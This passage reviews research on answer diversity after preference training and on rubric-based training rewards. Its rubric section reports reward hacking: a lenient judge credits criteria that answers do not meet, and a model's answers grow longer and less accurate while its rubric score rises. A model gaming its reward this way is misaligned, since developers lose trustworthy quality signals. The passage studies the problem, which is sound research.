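Losing variety can be an improvement if the lost answers were bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) therefore measures variety among answers that are good enough to use. Shypula, Li and colleagues gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying only what input the program would receive, and collected 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors, and two valid programs counted as different if they gave different results on the same inputs.

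Suppose a model writes 32 programs. Before preference training, ten of them run, and they do nine different things. After training, 24 run, and they do 14 different things. The working programs now repeat one another more often, but someone looking for ideas has 14 to choose from instead of nine.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in Llama and Tülu models. Models trained on preferences had more duplicates among their valid programs than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they wrote enough additional valid programs to score higher on usable variety. In code, the gain came from reinforcement learning, since the difference for DPO could easily be chance. Preference-trained models also scored higher in creative writing, where GPT-4.1 mini judged both quality and overlap.

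Their measure for code counts a working program and a broken one as different, which makes the totals harder to trust. If 16 of 32 programs worked and all 16 did the same thing, 52% of the pairs would still count as different, although the user would have only one usable idea. If all 32 worked and did the same thing, the score would be zero.

The objection is strongest when many answers are bad, as with base models or difficult code. Once nearly every answer is acceptable, as when maple is no worse than oak, further training has few bad answers left to remove, and more repetition is a loss. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) supports this with tests on uses for objects, unrelated words and fan fiction. The models' answers generally fell within the range of people's answers but covered less of it. Larger models had no consistent advantage, and adding more models brought smaller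 and smaller gains.

### Success criteria as training rewards

Quality scores in most of these methods come from a reward model, which can have its own bias towards long or vague answers. Developers can instead write success criteria into the reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, train models on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request. A language model checks each criterion, and in the standard version the reward is

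R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Their best version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, than training with a single overall score from a judge.

A rubric can specify what a vague request leaves out, but a poorly designed one can reward the generic coffee report. Suppose a sound recommendation on the price rise is worth 4 points, and revenue, subscriber numbers and cancellations are worth 2 each. The default report gives all three figures but no sound recommendation, and scores 0.6. A short answer with a sound recommendation but no figures scores 0.4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how easy criteria can make up for a missed essential one, and considers grouping criteria so that an answer must meet all those in a group to earn any points for them.

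The judge can also be too lenient. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check which criteria the answers met. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checking models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

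In about a fifth of these errors, the training judge had checked only whether the answer was on the right topic. Such a judge might accept "Customer retention will remain an important area of focus" as meeting a criterion about whether the higher price drove customers away.

Even good judging didn't solve the problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, and little on things it should leave out. The answers became more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) similarly found that conciseness declined while the total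 rubric score kept rising.

This looks a lot like replacing one default, a safe summary, with another, a long answer that states every fact on a likely checklist and may end by advising the reader to see a doctor. The evidence is indirect, because these studies measure quality and not whether different models' answers become more alike. The criteria themselves may make answers more alike, since language models write many of them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method that draws criteria from web pages, which could lead training to reward the web's usual points again.

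Changing the rubric's criteria during training makes them harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each step, and *RARE* (2026) replaces those that no longer separate good answers from bad. Neither method rewards variety. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies groups of answers that have lost their variety, but skips those groups instead of training the model to vary them. Training could multiply the rubric score by a variety score, as DARLING does with a reward model's score. *RISE-RL* (2026) describes combining rubric scores with varied answers as an open challenge and reports some progress on both.

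### Long texts and released assistants

The largest model in these tests of variety is the 70B Llama from 2024, and most of the others have about 8 or 9 billion parameters. The tasks are mainly short answers, lists and brief stories. Training on long texts takes far more computing, because the model has to write several complete versions for every request. *UniCreative* (2026), which trained on stories of up to 12,600 tokens, warns that academic groups may not be able to afford this. None of these studies tested whether a model trained for variety would find a different main point in a table of figures, or whether that point would be the one the reader needed.

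DivPO and DARLING come largely from researchers at Meta, but their papers describe experiments on Llama models rather than changes to a Meta assistant. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often when information is missing, but that claim isn't about the variety of its answers.

Outsiders can measure how varied a released assistant's answers are without knowing how it was trained. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten models with human stories written for the same Reddit prompts. People and automated judges decided which of two stories was more similar to a third. The human stories were consistently less alike than the models' stories. The leading commercial models could imitate individual human stories well but did not match the variety among them. Parikh's census also found that recent releases had not generally moved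 towards less common answers. If a later release did better, outsiders could not tell whether training for variety was the reason unless its developer disclosed what had changed or published checkpoints from before and after.
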